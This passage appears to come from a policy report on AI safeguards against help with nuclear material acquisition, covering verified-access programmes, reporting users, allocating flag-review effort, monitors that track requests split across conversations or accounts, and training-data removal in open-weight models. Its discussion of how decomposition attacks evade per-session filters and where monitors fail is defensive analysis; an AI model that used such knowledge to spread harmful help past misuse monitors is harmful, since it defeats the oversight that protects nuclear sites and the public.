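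Among lawful users, a refusal would mainly hinder customs officers and detector manufacturers, who have to study what their equipment misses. A developer can identify the organisations they work for, so verified access suits them well. A student writing about detectors could still learn in general terms how they work.

### Buying material and controlled goods

No private buyer has a lawful reason to look for weapons-usable material on the black market, so a model can refuse outright to help with that search. Questions about equipment, however, can have a lawful purpose. An exporter who asks whether a vacuum pump needs a licence is trying to obey the law, and refusing to answer makes an accidental violation more likely.

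In the harmful version, the user asks for a false description of the buyer or the pump's purpose. Anthropic's ban on falsified documents already covers a forged licence, so any gap is more likely to be in enforcement than in the rule. Adding examples of false end uses for controlled equipment to the filter's training data would be a small change that takes fairly little work.

A careful front company would ask only for help that any purchasing department might want, not for help with forgery. Reviewing an account's conversations together could reveal that it is gathering many of the parts for a single controlled process. A university laboratory might do the same, so it makes sense to ask who the customer is before restricting the account.

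### Who gets an exception, and who gets reported

Verified access already exists in two neighbouring fields. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for security professionals whose work the standard classifiers would interrupt. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Individuals can get only the lowest tier. Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation that seeks the highest tier.

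Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

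A nuclear version would have the advantage that regulators already license nuclear facilities and could confirm that an operator is genuine. But some of the cyber programme's conditions would suit nuclear sites poorly. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and some of those customers guard nuclear material. The programme also normally requires Anthropic to retain data to look for misuse, and a site that keeps its layout confidential may not want its questions stored on a developer's computers. Anthropic is preparing a way for eligible organisations to keep the data in cloud storage they control, which might help.

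Insiders are a more serious problem. Someone like the engineer who stole HEU at Podolsk would probably pass an identity check, because he worked at a nuclear institute. Verified access could give such a person more help than an anonymous outsider gets.

One partial remedy could be to copy the cyber programme, where access by default covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. An equivalent nuclear rule would let a security manager analyse only one site. Special access could also be limited to a small named team, which would exclude most employees who could remove material. The employer would be able to read the team's conversations, so a dishonest member would have to expect a colleague to read theirs.

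Referral to the authorities is for cases where refusing to answer is not enough. If someone claims to have plutonium for sale, a refusal does not help recover it. Most of the known smugglers were caught through undercover buyers or informers, so a prompt report could give the police a chance to find both the seller and the material.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covers a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Blocking users is a lesser step than reporting them. Anthropic promises in its usage policy to report child sexual abuse to the relevant authorities, but it makes no such promise in its rules on weapons.

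A developer could publish a rule that it reports users to the authorities over nuclear material only when there is strong cause, such as a credible claim to possess weapons-usable material or a specific plan against a real site. A person should decide whether to report, because a mistake could send armed police to a novelist's home. If the evidence against the user is weak but the threat to a site seems real, the developer could warn the site without naming anyone. It would also have to decide which government to tell when the user, the site and the company are in three different countries.

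### Adding rules or moving effort

Developers could give acquisition help more attention either by adding rules on it to their existing restrictions on design or by moving effort from design to acquisition. Neither Lackner and Kara nor the Frontier Model Forum proposes relaxing the restrictions on design.

Adding rules on acquisition closes the gap in developers' written policies without giving up protection against states, which may already have the material. A company can name theft and smuggling in its policy, write some refusal examples and test the result within weeks. More work follows when the new filters flag ordinary shippers and recruiters and somebody has to review the flags. If the rules are too broad, users will learn to avoid the model for harmless work.

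Moving effort from weapon design to acquisition would put staff where AI help could probably make the most difference, since nuclear material is hard to obtain. It might also spare physics students some needless refusals. But it would save little work on existing filters, such as the one Anthropic built with the NNSA, because most of that work is done. Harmful requests are also harder to spot in acquisition than in weapon design, which has a distinctive vocabulary.

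The size of that last problem depends on how many flags are real. As an invented example, suppose a team can review 1,000 flagged conversations a week, and that one in 100 conversations flagged for design is harmful, but only one in 500 flagged for acquisition. If the team reviews only design flags, it finds ten harmful conversations a week. If it spends half its time on acquisition flags instead, it finds five about design and one about acquisition. The change is worthwhile only if catching that one acquisition case prevents more harm than catching the five design cases the team now misses.

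However, a sensible team reviews the most suspicious flags first. If nine of the ten harmful design conversations are among the 500 highest-scoring flags, a team that moves the other half of its time to acquisition misses one design case and catches one more acquisition case. Moving some staff can therefore make sense where a team has already dealt with its strongest design flags. This would not justify letting models answer more questions about design.

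Until someone shows that models help more with acquisition than with design, adding rules about acquisition is safer than shifting effort away from design. A developer that later measured a large difference would have a reason to shift more of its effort to acquisition.

### Requests in pieces

All these measures become weaker if a user spreads a harmful project over many conversations that each look harmless. Isak and Dressman tested a way to detect this. Experts list the parts a harmful project requires, and the system records which of them a model has given to one account over time. It flags the account when enough of the list is complete. On 336 scenarios about phishing and incendiary devices, this method caught 75.0 per cent of the misuse, while a filter that judged each session separately caught 44.6 per cent.

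The improvement came with more false alarms. If half the scenarios were harmful, the published percentages imply that the session-by-session filter raised three false alarms and the new method raised six, or about 3.6 per cent of the harmless scenarios. That rate is too high for blocking answers but may be tolerable for choosing which accounts a person should review.

Acquisition help would be a harder test for the system than phishing. A freight company asks about routes, schedules and customs forms all year, so its questions would soon match much of a smuggling list. To avoid flagging ordinary businesses, the system would need to require at least one distinctly nuclear item, such as a controlled material or the defences of a particular site. Nuclear security experts would have to write the list, and it could catch only the kinds of plot they had thought of.

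Isak and Dressman's method follows a single account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, compared conversations across accounts in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8 per cent of cyberattacks, while the best filter judging conversations one by one caught 55 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The monitor caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier and added almost no delay for about 99 per cent of traffic.

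Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues say it does not solve the problem. A popular chatbot has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each one about nuclear theft. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes that a service can't provide strong protection with few mistaken refusals unless it has an independent signal, such as a reliable way of linking accounts or permission limited to particular tasks. This is a good argument for verified access, which provides both signals.

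### Information that is already public

Limiting AI help with combining information about nuclear sites mainly hinders people who couldn't have made sense of the documents alone. Experts mostly lose time, because they can still find the documents online and combine them themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum and Lackner and Kara both raise the possibility of publishing less about nuclear facilities. This would affect users of every model, including models that refuse nothing. But it would also make it harder for residents and journalists to check whether a plant is safe, and people would still have the copies they have already made. A regulator could begin by withholding details that add to an attacker's knowledge but contribute little to public debate, and could use a model to check its documents before release.

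### Models that anyone can alter

Refusals, account review and verified access fail once somebody runs an altered open-weight model in private. Its developer can instead leave dangerous information out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material.

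The cuts reduced the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling its failure rate. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so an attacker could regain about half of the lost ability by switching to it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The cuts may therefore have left in place whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and removing material from the start of training might achieve more. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so the cuts evidently did not ruin it for ordinary programming.

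Removing training data would probably do even less to prevent acquisition help. Hacking is a fairly distinct subject, yet general programming skill seems to have preserved most of the ability to hack. Planning a theft or a shipment draws on security, transport and business knowledge that a useful model needs. A developer could leave out documents about particular nuclear sites, but a model with web access could look them up.

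Specialised writing on weapons physics is easier to separate from other training data, so removing data works better for preventing design help than acquisition help. This is another reason for open-weight developers to keep up their work on preventing design help, where they have the best chance of a safeguard that survives release. When someone has a private copy of a model, protection against acquisition has to come mainly from site security, border controls and checks by sellers.
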